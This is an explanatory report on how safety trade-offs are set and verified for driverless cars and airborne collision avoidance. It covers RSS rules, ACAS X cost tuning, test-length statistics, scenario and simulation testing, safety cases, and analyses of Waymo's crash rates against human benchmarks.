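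Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proved that a car following the rule will never hit the car ahead if the assumptions hold. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) used a theorem prover, software that checks each step of a proof, to confirm this for travel along a lane. The proofs don't cover perception errors, and they assume a value for b_f, which the rear car can't measure. A very high value covers almost every case but leads to extremely defensive driving. If the car assumed that any vehicle ahead could stop instantly, as in the table's last row, traffic could not flow normally.

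RSS also covers cutting in, right of way, limited visibility and evasive action. It is meant to keep the car from ever causing a crash, since no car can avoid every crash that others cause. According to *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021), RSS in effect separates acceptable assertive driving from unacceptable aggressive driving, and where that line falls depends on what a society accepts. The following-distance rule makes the rear car responsible for keeping a safe gap, so a driverless car that brakes for no reason and is hit from behind has not broken the rule, even though its own error led to the crash.

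### Collisions and needless alerts in ACAS X

Large airliners carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft gets too close. Too many alerts make it less safe. Kuchar and Drumm (2007) warn in *The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System* that false alarms may lead pilots to distrust the system and ignore it. Engineers wrote its rules by hand over many years. *Model-Based Optimization of Airborne Collision Avoidance Logic* (Kochenderfer, Chryssanthacopoulos and colleagues, 2010) reports that the justification for some of these rules has been lost.

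ACAS X, the family of systems that includes ACAS Xu, replaces those rules with explicit costs. Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos (2011), in *Robust Airborne Collision Avoidance through Dynamic Programming*, used these values in an early prototype:

| Event | Cost |
|---|---|
| Near mid-air collision | 1 |
| First alert | 0.01 |
| Telling the pilot to climb or descend faster | 0.009 |
| Reversing the instruction | 0.01 |
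| Each second without an alert | −0.0001 |

A near mid-air collision usually means that two aircraft pass within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. In the prototype, one such event carried the same penalty as 100 alerts. Ignoring the smaller penalties, an alert was therefore worth giving if it reduced the chance of a near-collision by more than one percentage point. The researchers wrote that they chose the penalties "somewhat arbitrarily".

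A computer then finds the cheapest option in every situation:

J(s) = minimum over a of [C(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) × J(s′)]

Here s is the current situation, including the aircraft's heights and speeds, and a is an option, such as "climb" or "no alert". C is the immediate cost, P is the probability that situation s′ follows a second later, and J is the lowest expected cost from then on. The computer starts at the moment the aircraft would be closest and works backwards one second at a time.

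Using this method on a simplified example, Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos (2012) found in *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* that when two aircraft are at almost the same height, it can be best to delay the alert until it is clearer which will end up higher.

Suppose a collision-avoidance system assigns a penalty of 1 to a near-collision and 0.01 to each alert or reversal. An immediate alert leaves a 0.5% chance of a near-collision and a 30% chance of needing a reversal, so its expected penalty is 0.01 + 0.005 + 0.003 = 0.018. If the system waits a few seconds, there is a 60% chance that the aircraft will separate without an alert. Otherwise it gives a late alert, which leaves a 1% chance of a near-collision. The expected penalty for waiting is 0.4 × (0.01 + 0.01) = 0.008, so waiting is better. If a late alert left a 5% chance of a near-collision, the expected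 penalty for waiting would be 0.024, and the system should alert immediately.

A collision avoidance system can give absurd instructions while minimizing the penalties its designers set. *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System* (Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson, 2013) reports that the first full version for airliners reversed its instructions nearly five times as often as TCAS. In one simulated encounter, it reversed them ten times in 21 seconds and still failed to resolve the conflict. The team raised the penalty for a first reversal and made the penalty for any further reversal infinite. They also added a penalty that grew with the difference between the advised climb or descent and the aircraft's current vertical motion.

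After nine rounds of tuning over fifteen months, simulations compared the two systems:

| Measure | Change from TCAS |
|---|---|
| Risk of a near-collision | 59% lower |
| Climb and descend alerts that disrupt the flight | 28% fewer |
| Instructions to cross the other aircraft's altitude | 53% fewer |
| Instructions to climb or descend faster | 6% more |

The total number of alerts also fell, by 59% according to the paper's summary and 50% according to one passage. The rise in the last row came from a deliberate choice to start with the gentlest safe instruction and strengthen it if necessary.

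ACAS X was thus both safer and less disruptive than TCAS. Better prediction reduces both misses and false alarms, and designers divide the benefit between the two by setting the penalty for each. The laboratory that developed ACAS X made the comparison, but it used millions of simulated encounters based on radar data and replayed more than 100,000 real ones. In the simulations, both systems caused some near-collisions by intervening, but ACAS X caused half as many as TCAS.

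### Have robotaxis become more assertive?

Waymo managers said in 2025 that the company was making its cars more assertive because hesitant ones held up traffic in busy cities. For example, suppose a car needs 4 seconds to turn across oncoming traffic, and 1,200 cars an hour approach at random intervals. If it requires a 7-second gap, it will wait about 21 seconds on average. If it accepts a 5-second gap, the average wait falls to about 8 seconds, but its margin for error shrinks from 3 seconds to 1.

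There is little public evidence about the effect on safety. *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, June 2026) summarises a CNN investigation that found close calls with pedestrians and cyclists. More assertive driving could have caused these close calls and the November incidents involving police, but errors in recognising the situation could equally have caused them. The available accounts don't trace any of them to a change in driving style.

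The school bus violations are the best-documented case of a car moving when it should have been more cautious, but Waymo traced the original fault to a change in the car's predictions, not to a decision to drive more assertively.

To measure the effect, Waymo could run the older and newer settings on the same streets at the same times. It could then compare how often other drivers brake hard, pedestrians step back or the car blocks traffic. A difference would take much longer to show up in crashes alone.

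### Who chooses the numbers?

Developers make most of the choices between safety and efficiency. Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025) point out in *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* that a developer's choice applies to every vehicle, whereas a human driver decides case by case. They asked 18 experts about an automated car stuck behind a slow cyclist, with an empty opposite lane, a line it may not legally cross and a passenger who must get to a meeting on time. The experts consistently put safety first but were flexible about traffic rules in some circumstances. They were recruited through professional contacts and referrals, so their answers do not show what cyclists or the wider public would accept.

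Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set the RSS values, because those values determine what every driver may assume about others. A common standard would also stop companies from competing by shortening the gaps their vehicles keep. But it would need different values for different vehicles and road surfaces, and a regulator could set them too cautiously.

ACAS X had more outside involvement. The FAA sponsored its development, and the team tested it against pilots' needs and planned to develop international standards. The published work is unusually open about the method, but even Holland and colleagues, who describe which costs the team changed, do not give the final values.

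The investigation of a fatal crash made Uber's one-second delay and braking limits public. In 2019, American companies could choose whether to submit a safety self-assessment to the federal government, which did not have to approve it. Uber published its first one almost eight months after the crash. The NTSB recommended making these reports compulsory for companies testing on public roads, and NHTSA (2020) replied the following March. However, a general safety report need not include settings such as a following distance or a braking threshold.

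Companies have some reason to keep such settings private, since rivals could copy them and a driver who knew exactly when a robotaxi would give way could exploit that. In a learned planner, there may also be no single number to disclose, because the trade-off depends on the training examples and rewards. In the Singapore simulation by Wang and colleagues, for example, the car earned 1 point for arriving and lost 0.75 for crashing. On those points alone, setting off would be better than staying put whenever the chance of crashing was below 57%. But there was also a penalty for straying from human habits, so someone who read only the points could badly misjudge how the car would drive.

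Regulators could instead require companies to report how their cars behave, including the following distance they keep at each speed, the gaps in traffic they accept when turning, and how often they brake hard unnecessarily. Outsiders could check some of these figures with a roadside camera, without access to the company's software.

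## How can a developer show before launch that the risk is low enough?

After choosing settings such as the braking threshold and following distance, developers still need to estimate how many people the finished car will kill. The most direct way would be to drive it for long enough and count the deaths. Deaths are so rare that this would take years even with a large fleet, so before launch developers rely mainly on simulation, staged tests and a written argument that connects the results to the safety target.

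### How long would a road test have to be?

Suppose a vehicle fails r times per hour on average, and its failures are independent. The chance that it completes T hours without a failure is e^(−rT). The developer wants a test so long that a vehicle with a failure rate of r or worse would be unlikely to pass. If C is the required confidence, the chance of passing must be no more than 1 − C, so the shortest test is:

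T = −ln(1 − C) / r

For 95% confidence, −ln(0.05) is about 3. If the target allows one failure every 100 hours, for example, the vehicle has to run for about 300 hours without a failure. The formula also works in miles.

In 2016, Kalra and Paddock applied this method to American roads in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND. They used a death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that its rate is no higher, a driverless fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death. That would take a hundred cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 mph. A single death during the test would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles.

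Showing that the cars are better than human drivers takes much longer:

| What the developer wants to show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than human drivers', with no failures in the test | 275 million miles | 3.9 million miles | 1.6 million miles |
| A rate 20% lower than human drivers' | 11 billion miles | 161 million miles | 65 million miles |

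In the second row, a fleet that is truly 20% better has an 80% chance of proving it. Developers can therefore measure crashes and perhaps injuries directly, but not deaths. Common crashes are only a partial guide to fatal ones, because a car that rarely hits anything in slow traffic might still fail to recognise a person lying in the road.

At the EU's indicative figure of one death per 10 million hours, the test would take 30 million hours, or 900 million miles at 30 mph. Aviation's limit for a catastrophic failure condition is one in a billion flight hours, so the test would take 3 billion hours, or about 340 years with a thousand aircraft flying nonstop.

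These calculations leave out anything the developer knew before the test. Bayesian methods combine test results with earlier evidence, which can shorten or lengthen the test. In an example with 43 deaths, *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) found that a deliberately cautious Bayesian method required 10 to 20 times as many miles as RAND's approach.

### Why repairs and updates weaken the evidence

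The formula applies to a single, unchanged version of the software. Developers normally repair the faults that a test reveals, which improves the software but creates a new version that the test did not cover.

Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) examines whether a record of steady improvement could replace a long test of the final version. In one experiment they analysed, a program's chance of giving a wrong answer fell from 98% to less than 0.1% as programmers removed the first six bugs. But each remaining bug caused failures less often and so took longer to find. If the trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach one failure in a billion ten-hour flights, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years of running the program.

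Driverless cars get new software far more often than aircraft do. To repeat the 275-million-mile test within a month, an operator would need about 15,000 cars driving non-stop at 25 mph, more than three times Waymo's driverless fleet in November 2026.

Much of the old evidence remains relevant after an update, because most of the software still behaves as it did. But there is a small chance that the update has made something much worse. If there is a 5% chance that it makes fatal crashes ten times as frequent, the expected rate of fatal crashes rises by 45%, however many miles the old version drove safely. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) cites methods for carrying evidence across an update, some of which assume that the new version is an improvement. The update behind Waymo's school bus violations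 shows that this assumption can be wrong.

Salako and Muhammad study test records that lack detail. In their example, a safety monitor makes 50,000 decisions and gets four wrong: two needless interventions and two missed hazards. If the log records only "four errors", an assessor can't tell how many were missed hazards. They show that such data can make the monitor look safer than it is, even when the assessor tries to use it cautiously.

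Classifying the errors is also difficult. If the monitor brakes and no crash follows, it may have prevented one or braked for no reason, so analysts have to reconstruct what the car would have done otherwise. They face the same problem whenever a safety driver takes control of a test car.

### Adding up the risk by scenario

Scenario testing divides driving into situations and examines each one separately. The developer then estimates the total:

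risk = Σ (how often a scenario occurs × chance of a crash when it does × harm per crash)

A simplified calculation, with invented figures, might look like this:

| Scenario | Encounters per million miles | Chance of a crash | Deaths per crash | Deaths per 100 million miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van | 50 | 1 in 500 | 0.02 | 0.20 |
| An oncoming car turns across the lane | 200 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
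| The vehicle ahead brakes hard | 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.001 | 0.01 |
| Total | | | | 0.23 |

The total is about a fifth of the American death rate. The developer can estimate it without driving hundreds of millions of miles because it doesn't have to wait for the scenarios to occur. To show with 95% confidence that the car hits no more than one in 500 pedestrians who step out, the developer needs about 1,500 tests without a collision. A team could stage these in months on a track with a dummy, whereas 1,500 such encounters on public roads would take 30 million miles of driving.

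The frequencies matter as much as the test results. If pedestrians step out twice as often in a new city, the total rises from 0.23 to 0.43, even though the car drives the same way.

Road tests can still work for fairly common hazards. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) analyses an example from ISO 21448 in which automatic emergency braking may brake needlessly no more often than human drivers have rear-end collisions. Suppose a country's drivers cover 3 trillion miles a year and have 2 million such collisions, or one every 1.5 million miles. The test then requires 4.5 million miles without needless braking. This criterion is cautious because needless braking does not always cause a crash.

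Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, compared scenario tests with mileage from ordinary driving and found that neither is always better. Scenario tests efficiently measure dangers the developer has listed, while ordinary driving also samples dangers nobody thought of.

### Making rare events common in simulation

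A simulator can run thousands of encounters an hour, but most will be uneventful. Importance sampling makes dangerous encounters more common and then corrects for the change. Each simulated crash counts in proportion to how likely its situation is on a real road:

weight = probability on the road ÷ probability in the simulation

Suppose 0.1% of encounters with a vehicle ahead involve emergency braking, and a driverless car crashes in 2% of those encounters and in no others. Its true crash rate is one in 50,000 encounters. If the simulator copied real traffic, 10,000 encounters would include about ten emergencies, and there would be an 82% chance of seeing no crash.

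The developer instead makes half the encounters emergencies:

- The car faces 5,000 emergencies and crashes in about 100 of them.
- Each crash has a weight of 0.001 ÷ 0.5, or 0.002.
- The estimated crash rate is 100 × 0.002 ÷ 10,000, or one in 50,000.

With 100 crashes, the estimate is accurate to within about 20%. A simulator that copied real traffic would have to run 5 million encounters to reach the same precision.

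The correction works only if the developer knows the real frequencies. If emergency braking occurs in 0.3% of encounters, the estimate is three times too low. The estimate also becomes unstable if the developer misjudges which situations are dangerous. Ordinary encounters have a weight of about 2 in this example, so a single crash in one of them would make the estimate 11 times higher.

*TeraSim* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar idea to continuous traffic. Its simulated road users imitate real driving data and respond to the car and to one another. Sun and colleagues added dangerous behaviours, each with a trigger, an action and a probability. For example, a driver closing quickly on a slower vehicle less than 20 metres ahead may fail to brake. Crash statistics set the overall frequency of these behaviours, and a learned program makes them more likely at moments that will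 challenge the car. Sun and colleagues report that this speeds up estimating crash rates by a factor of 1,000 to 100,000 without biasing the result.

In one study, Autoware, an open-source driving system, crashed 4.16 times per 1,000 miles over about 6,000 simulated runs. The study's figure for human drivers is 1.86 crashes per million miles, more than 2,000 times lower. The test covered only Autoware's planner, which received perfect information about traffic lights and surrounding objects, so the full system could do even worse.

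The experiment does not show how much of that difference comes from Autoware and how much from the simulator. A short road test could help settle this, because a car that would otherwise crash every 240 miles would need a safety driver's help within days. Such a test could not confirm a simulated rate of one fatal crash per billion miles.

The simulator also helped find faults. In one run with simulated sensors, a vehicle cut in front of the Autoware car, which braked to a stop. The other vehicle drove away, but the Autoware car started moving again so slowly that the vehicle behind ran into it. A test of only the cut-in would have ended with the successful stop and missed the collision.

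### Turning a safety target into a network requirement

A crash rate for the whole vehicle is of little use to the engineers who train one of its networks. They need to know how accurate that network has to be. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, works this out for a camera system that warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft approaches a "No Entry" sign:

1. Pilots also look out for the signs, so a missing warning is only a minor failure condition. The safety analysis lets the learned component miss a sign in 2 out of every 10,000 taxi operations.
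2. The network examines 12 images as the aircraft approaches. The software confirms the sign if the network detects it in at least 6 of them, so it takes 7 missed images to miss the sign.
3. If p is the chance of missing the sign in any one image, and the images are independent, the chance of missing it altogether is:

   P = Σ (from i = 7 to 12) [12! / (i! (12 − i)!)] × pⁱ × (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ

4. P stays within the limit as long as p is no more than about 12.4%. Pai sets the requirement at 10% to leave a margin.

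If the network missed 10% of images, the system would miss about one sign in 20,000. Surprisingly, a network with that miss rate appears good enough for a much more reliable system. Pai calculates that a developer would need about 26,000 independent images to check the network's miss rate closely enough.

### Why errors per image do not convert into failures per hour

Pai acknowledges that the 12 images are not really independent. At 30 knots, a pilot who takes 3 seconds to react and then brakes at 6 m/s² needs about 66 metres to stop. If the system starts looking for the sign at 85 metres, that leaves little more than a second to confirm it. Images taken within the same second look almost identical, so glare that hides the sign in one will probably hide it in all of them.

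Suppose a network misses every image of one sign in ten and no images of the others. It misses 10% of images, as the requirement allows, but also 10% of signs, which is 500 times the limit. Pai therefore uses the independence assumption to set the requirement but rules it out for checking whether a network meets the target. To check that, the developer has to test whole approaches to signs. By the test-length formula, about 15,000 independent approaches without a miss would be enough for 95% confidence.

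False alarms raise the same problem. Suppose a car's camera takes ten images a second, and its network reports an obstacle that isn't there in one image out of 10,000, or 3.6 times an hour. To filter out these errors, the car brakes only if the network reports the obstacle in three images in a row.

| How the errors occur | How often the car brakes needlessly |
|---|---|
| Independently of one another | Once in 28 million hours |
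| In runs of 36 images | Once in 10 hours |

The error rate per image is the same in both rows. To predict failures per hour, the developer also has to measure how errors cluster, for example by counting separate runs of errors in recorded drives. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) accounts for clustering by treating the chance that one failure follows another as a separate unknown.

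### What goes into a safety case

A developer may have track results, simulated crash rates, image tests and some road mileage. The developer has to explain in the safety case why this evidence, taken together, is enough.

AMLAS, a method from the University of York, helps developers build the part of the case that deals with a learned component. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, divide it into six stages:

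1. Describe the vehicle, its surroundings and what the component must do to keep people safe.
2. Translate this into measurable requirements for the network.
3. Collect suitable data and set some aside for the final check.
4. Train candidate networks, choose one and record the reasons.
5. Test the chosen network on the data that its developers have not used.
6. Install it in the vehicle, test it again and monitor it in service.

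Their example is a detector for stop signs, and in outline its safety case looks like this:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | The detector finds a stop sign on the car's path in at least 95% of images taken within 80 metres |
| Context | British roads, a particular camera, and stated ranges of rain, fog and light |
| Argument | The 95% figure gives the car enough time to stop, the data suit the task, the network reaches the figure on new images, and it still does so on the car's own computer |
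| Evidence | Braking calculations, label checks, test results and trials of the installed system |
| Doubts | The images come from Germany, and the car's computer needs a compressed version of the network |

To resolve these doubts, staff remove German signs that do not exist in Britain, and engineers repeat the tests on the compressed network.

*Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* (2023) describes three sources of doubt. The context may be wrong, for instance if it leaves out the stop signs that road workers hold up. The evidence may be poor, as the German images could be. Or the conclusion may not follow from the evidence. The 95% figure has this weakness. It refers to images, so a detector could meet it and still miss one type of stop sign every time.

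UL 4600 covers the whole vehicle. It lists topics and known pitfalls that the safety case must address, unless the developer can explain why one does not apply. It sets no maximum crash rate or minimum test distance. This suits a technology that changes quickly, but two companies could follow the standard and accept quite different levels of risk.

A written case lets a critic challenge a particular step, which is hard to do when the developer says only that the car has passed its tests, but the case can still persuade people and be wrong. Teams have used AMLAS for a wildfire alert system and for automatic braking, which shows that the method is workable but not that it prevents accidents. Paterson and colleagues themselves regard it as an open question how to define precise safety measures for a network and how to justify the choice of data.

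### The gap between simulation and reality

Simulated images differ from real ones, and simulated drivers may be more predictable than real people. More computing power does not solve this problem. The real crash rate can be as high as:

a + b

where a is the chance of a crash in the simulator and b is the chance that the real car crashes when the simulated one does not. Extra simulation makes the estimate of a more precise but reveals nothing about b. Suppose the simulator gives one crash in 50,000 encounters, and the developer has repeated 3,000 of them on a track without finding a case in which only the real car crashed. With 95% confidence, those tests show only that b is no higher than about one in 1,000, so the developer cannot claim a real crash rate much below that.

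Developers can learn more from their tests by comparing how the real and simulated cars behave, since comparing crashes alone ignores most of the data. If the real car brakes half a second later than the simulated one, they learn that the simulator is wrong without waiting for a collision. They can also concentrate the track tests on the scenarios that contribute most to the total risk. These are good reasons to trust a well-checked simulator more than the formula suggests, though how much more is still a matter of judgement. Zhao and colleagues offer a formal way to reason from simulated results to real ones, which they call a first step.

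Betschinske and colleagues reviewed the published methods for reducing road testing and found that none could fully replace it. But a draft technical specification they quote, ISO/TS 5083, suggests that Level 3 cars need only about as much road testing as current Level 2 cars, whereas the usual calculation would require more than any company could do.

### Scenarios that nobody listed

A scenario that is missing from the list adds nothing to the estimated risk, however dangerous it is. A team that had never heard of a police traffic break would not have tested one. Simulators such as TeraSim can combine known behaviours in unexpected ways, as they did in the rear-end crash, but people still have to program the individual behaviours.

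Road mileage helps here because real traffic can include events the developer did not imagine. The number of new types of event a fleet is still encountering also gives a rough idea of how many remain. But neither can rule out a rare, deadly surprise before launch. Salako and Muhammad cite a partial answer called confidence bootstrapping, in which a developer starts with a small deployment and uses each safe period to justify a slightly larger one. This limits the harm from an unknown fault, but it still exposes people on the streets where the vehicles first run to that risk.

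### Developers who assess themselves

The developer usually chooses the scenarios, estimates their frequency, builds the simulator and decides when the tests are sufficient. Each of these choices can lower the estimated risk even if everyone is honest. For example, Boeing's severity rating for MCAS rested partly on the company's own assumption about how pilots would react.

Companies can fairly argue that only they know the system well enough to find its weak points. Under AMLAS, the people who train the network do not see the final test data, so they cannot tune the network to it. UL 4600 also requires an independent assessment, but the assessor can come from inside the company. Even an outside assessor often depends on the developer for payment, test logs and access to the simulator. Assessors are in a much stronger position if they can add scenarios that the developer has not seen and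 publish their objections.

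## How safe have driverless cars been on the road?

Once a fleet is in service, its operator can count real crashes instead of estimating them. American companies must report their crashes but not their mileage, and Waymo is the only robotaxi company that publishes enough mileage data for outsiders to calculate a crash rate. Most of the evidence on driverless cars is therefore about Waymo.

### Waymo's results through June 2026

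Waymo's online safety hub covers 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. It compares Waymo's crashes with the number that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The counts in the first three rows follow from the percentages and differences that Waymo publishes:

| Type of crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
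|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |
| Injury crash with a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Injury crash with a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| Injury crash with a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% |

These totals combine many versions of the software, so good results from old versions could hide a recent decline in safety. As a rough check, subtracting the totals in Waymo's June 2026 update, which ran to the end of March, leaves the results for the following three months. In that period, Waymo had about 28 injury crashes, roughly 83% fewer than the 162 or so that human drivers would have had, so there is no sign of a decline.

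### How Waymo builds the human benchmark

Waymo's crashes come from reports that NHTSA has required since 2021 under its Standing General Order. For human drivers, Waymo calculates the benchmark in four steps:

1. It takes police crash records and annual mileage for the counties where it operates, keeping only passenger vehicles and leaving out freeways.
2. It counts crashed vehicles, not crashes.
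3. It adjusts for the parts of each city where its cars drive most.
4. For injury crashes, it adds an estimate of those that nobody reported to the police.

The second step matters because most crashes involve more than one vehicle. If two human drivers each travel 100 miles and then collide, that is one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100. A Waymo that hits another company's car after 100 miles has also crashed once in 100. In 2022, the United States had 1.9 police-reported crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. Comparing Waymo with the lower figure would make it look about 75% worse than it is.

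For the third step, Waymo divides each city into small areas and calculates, in simplified form:

benchmark = Σ (share of Waymo's miles in an area × human crash rate in that area)

Crash rates are usually higher in dense districts, so this adjustment can raise the benchmark considerably. The injury figures for each city show how much depends on it:

| City | Waymo, injury crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Reduction |
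|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% |
| San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% |
| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% |
| Austin | 0.52 | 3.25 | 84% |
| Atlanta | 0.81 | 6.44 | 87% |

Waymo's crash rate is fairly similar everywhere, but the human benchmark is more than three times as high in San Francisco as in Phoenix. The large reduction in San Francisco therefore comes mainly from the high human crash rate that Waymo calculates there.

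The fourth step uses a national estimate that drivers fail to report 32% of injury crashes. Without this correction, the expected number of injury crashes falls from 1,024 to about 696, and Waymo's reduction falls from 82% to 74%. In September, Waymo announced that at least 841 people had avoided injury because of its cars, assuming at least one injured person per crash. Without the correction, the figure would be about 513. Some correction is reasonable, because Waymo has to report every injury it knows of and many human drivers don't report theirs, but the national estimate may not fit these five cities. Waymo makes no such correction for serious crashes or airbag deployments, which probably makes those two benchmarks slightly too low.

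Waymo counts crashes regardless of who was at fault, as Koopman and Widen recommend. The count therefore doesn't depend on the company's own view of who caused a crash, but it includes many crashes that Waymo could not have prevented. Its 183 injury crashes include 88 rear-end collisions, only 48% fewer than expected. It had 15 injury collisions between vehicles at intersections, 96% fewer than the expected 404.

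### Can three serious crashes support a 95% reduction?

Three is a small number, and chance alone could have made it one or seven. When events are rare and independent, the Poisson distribution gives the probability of seeing exactly k of them when the long-run average is m:

P(k) = e^(−m) × mᵏ / k!

The 95% interval for the average number of serious crashes runs from 0.62 to 8.77. If the true average were 0.62, there would be only a 2.5% chance of seeing three or more serious crashes, and if it were 8.77, there would be only a 2.5% chance of seeing three or fewer. Dividing both limits by the expected 58 gives between 1% and 15% of the human rate, a reduction of 85% to 99%.

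That interval accounts for chance but not for mistakes in the data. Waymo counts a crash as serious only if a police report confirms it, and lists the crash as "unknown" if it cannot get the report in time. If five of the unknown crashes were serious, the reduction would fall to 86%, with an interval from 73% to 94%. If the benchmark were twice as high as it should be, the original three crashes would still mean a reduction of at least 70%. The exact figure of 95% is uncertain, but only very large errors would remove the advantage.

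Waymo reported a 92% reduction in serious crashes in its March 2026 update, at 170 million miles, and a 94% reduction in its June update. All three percentages are consistent with the same three crashes divided by a growing number of miles. At Waymo's earlier rate, the latest 51 million miles would have produced about 0.7 serious crashes, so having none is not evidence that the cars have improved.

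### Why deaths are still too few to compare

Waymo does not report deaths separately, because it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant result. An independent study, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), counted 4,895 human drivers involved in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles in four of Waymo's urban areas, excluding freeways. At that rate, human drivers would have been in about six fatal crashes over Waymo's 271 million miles.

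Waymo's total for serious crashes includes deaths, so its cars were in at most three fatal crashes, unless some are among the unknown cases. In January 2025, for example, a speeding car hit a line of vehicles waiting at a red light in San Francisco and killed a person in one of them. An empty Waymo was also in the line. The possible results are:

| Fatal crashes involving a Waymo | Share of the human rate | 95% interval |
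|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | 0.4% to 93% |
| 2 | 33% | 4% to 120% |
| 3 | 50% | 10% to 146% |

With one fatal crash, the evidence would narrowly favour Waymo. With two or three, Waymo's rate could still be higher than that of human drivers. The figure of six expected fatal crashes is also approximate, because it is based on a human crash rate for whole urban areas, including fast roads where Waymo rarely drives.

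Waymo would need to drive far more miles to show whether its death rate is lower than that of human drivers. If its true rate were half theirs, it would need about 1.2 billion miles in total for an 80% chance of showing a difference. In June, it was driving more than 4 million miles a week. At that pace, it would take over four more years to reach that total. Until then, data on serious injuries can give only a partial indication of its death rate.

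### What other studies found

Waymo's researchers developed the hub's method in journal papers. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) applied it to 56.7 million miles and divided the crashes into 11 types. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections, which is still the case in the hub's data. The paper passed peer review at *Traffic Injury Prevention*, so outside experts examined the method, but the study is not independent.

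Swiss Re, which insures insurance companies, worked with Waymo to count liability claims, in which someone asks a vehicle's insurer to pay for damage or injury. Unlike the hub's crash counts, these claims give some indication of who was responsible. The first study, over 3.8 million miles, found 76% fewer property damage claims and no injury claims. The second, over 25.3 million miles, found 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims.

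The second result for injuries is based on two claims, compared with an expected 26, so the reduction could be from about 72% to 99%. One reason to take the work seriously is that an insurer loses money if it underestimates a risk. But Waymo employees helped write it, and Waymo published the second report.

The most independent of these studies was conducted and paid for by IIHS, the insurers' research institute. Teoh and colleagues used reports from 2021 to 2024, when companies had to report almost any contact, including a car scraping its underside on a driveway. Three researchers read the incident descriptions and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police, ignoring the cost of the sensors and how well known the company was.

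The sample contained 372 driverless Waymo crashes, or about 7.4 per million miles, nearly twice the rate of police-reported crashes for human drivers. Only 64 of them seemed serious enough for a person to report. Counting only those, Waymo's rate was 1.28 per million miles, 68% lower than the human rate of 4.06. Allowing for chance alone, the reduction could be anywhere from 60% to 75%. For injury crashes, the reduction was 81%, close to the hub's figure.

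These judgements are subjective, but Teoh and colleagues checked them against official data, which recorded police involvement in 68% of the crashes they considered reportable, 42% of the borderline ones and 16% of the rest. They counted borderline crashes against Waymo. The study is a preprint, and it depends on Waymo's mileage and crash descriptions. Teoh and Kidd had also worked with Waymo researchers on a checklist for such studies.

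In San Francisco, Teoh and colleagues found a reduction of only 35%, and with just 25 Waymo crashes there, the true figure could be anywhere from about 4% to 58%. Their benchmark for human drivers is 1.27 injury crashes per million miles across the whole urban area, including Oakland. Waymo's benchmark for the districts where it drives is 6.71. The hub's San Francisco rate of 0.67 would still be about 47% below the lower benchmark. That comparison works against Waymo, because the hub includes minor injuries that might never reach a police report.

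Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, avoided the mileage problem by asking which types of crash driverless cars have, not how often they crash. The paper has one author and names no institution or funder. Jang used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to classify the crash descriptions from all companies, then compared driverless crashes from 2021 to 2024 with a national sample of human ones. Two differences appeared under every definition Jang tried:

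- Crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path made up 23% to 46% as large a share of driverless crashes as of human ones.
- The equivalent figure for crashes involving a single vehicle was 19% to 56%.

In the more severe rear-end crashes, driverless cars hit the vehicle ahead about 12 times for every 100 times that another vehicle hit them from behind. For human drivers, the two numbers are equal. This does not prove that driverless cars crash less, because a fleet's crashes could be mostly mild and still too frequent. But the pattern is consistent with the reductions that Waymo reports, and it remained when Jang left Waymo out of the analysis, though with a much wider margin of error.

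The companies write the crash descriptions themselves, and their wording can affect the results. The recorded points of contact showed that the automated car had struck the other vehicle in 26 cases, but the language model identified only seven of these from the descriptions. Jang therefore used the recorded contact points for the rear-end result.

### Objections to the comparison

Quartz reports that critics want more independent evaluations because much of the data comes from Waymo or its partners. Waymo replies that anyone can download the data and repeat the calculations. Repeating them makes it easy to find arithmetic mistakes, but not crashes that are missing from the data. Large-scale concealment still seems unlikely, because NHTSA can investigate incomplete reports and the IIHS study reached a similar result by another method.

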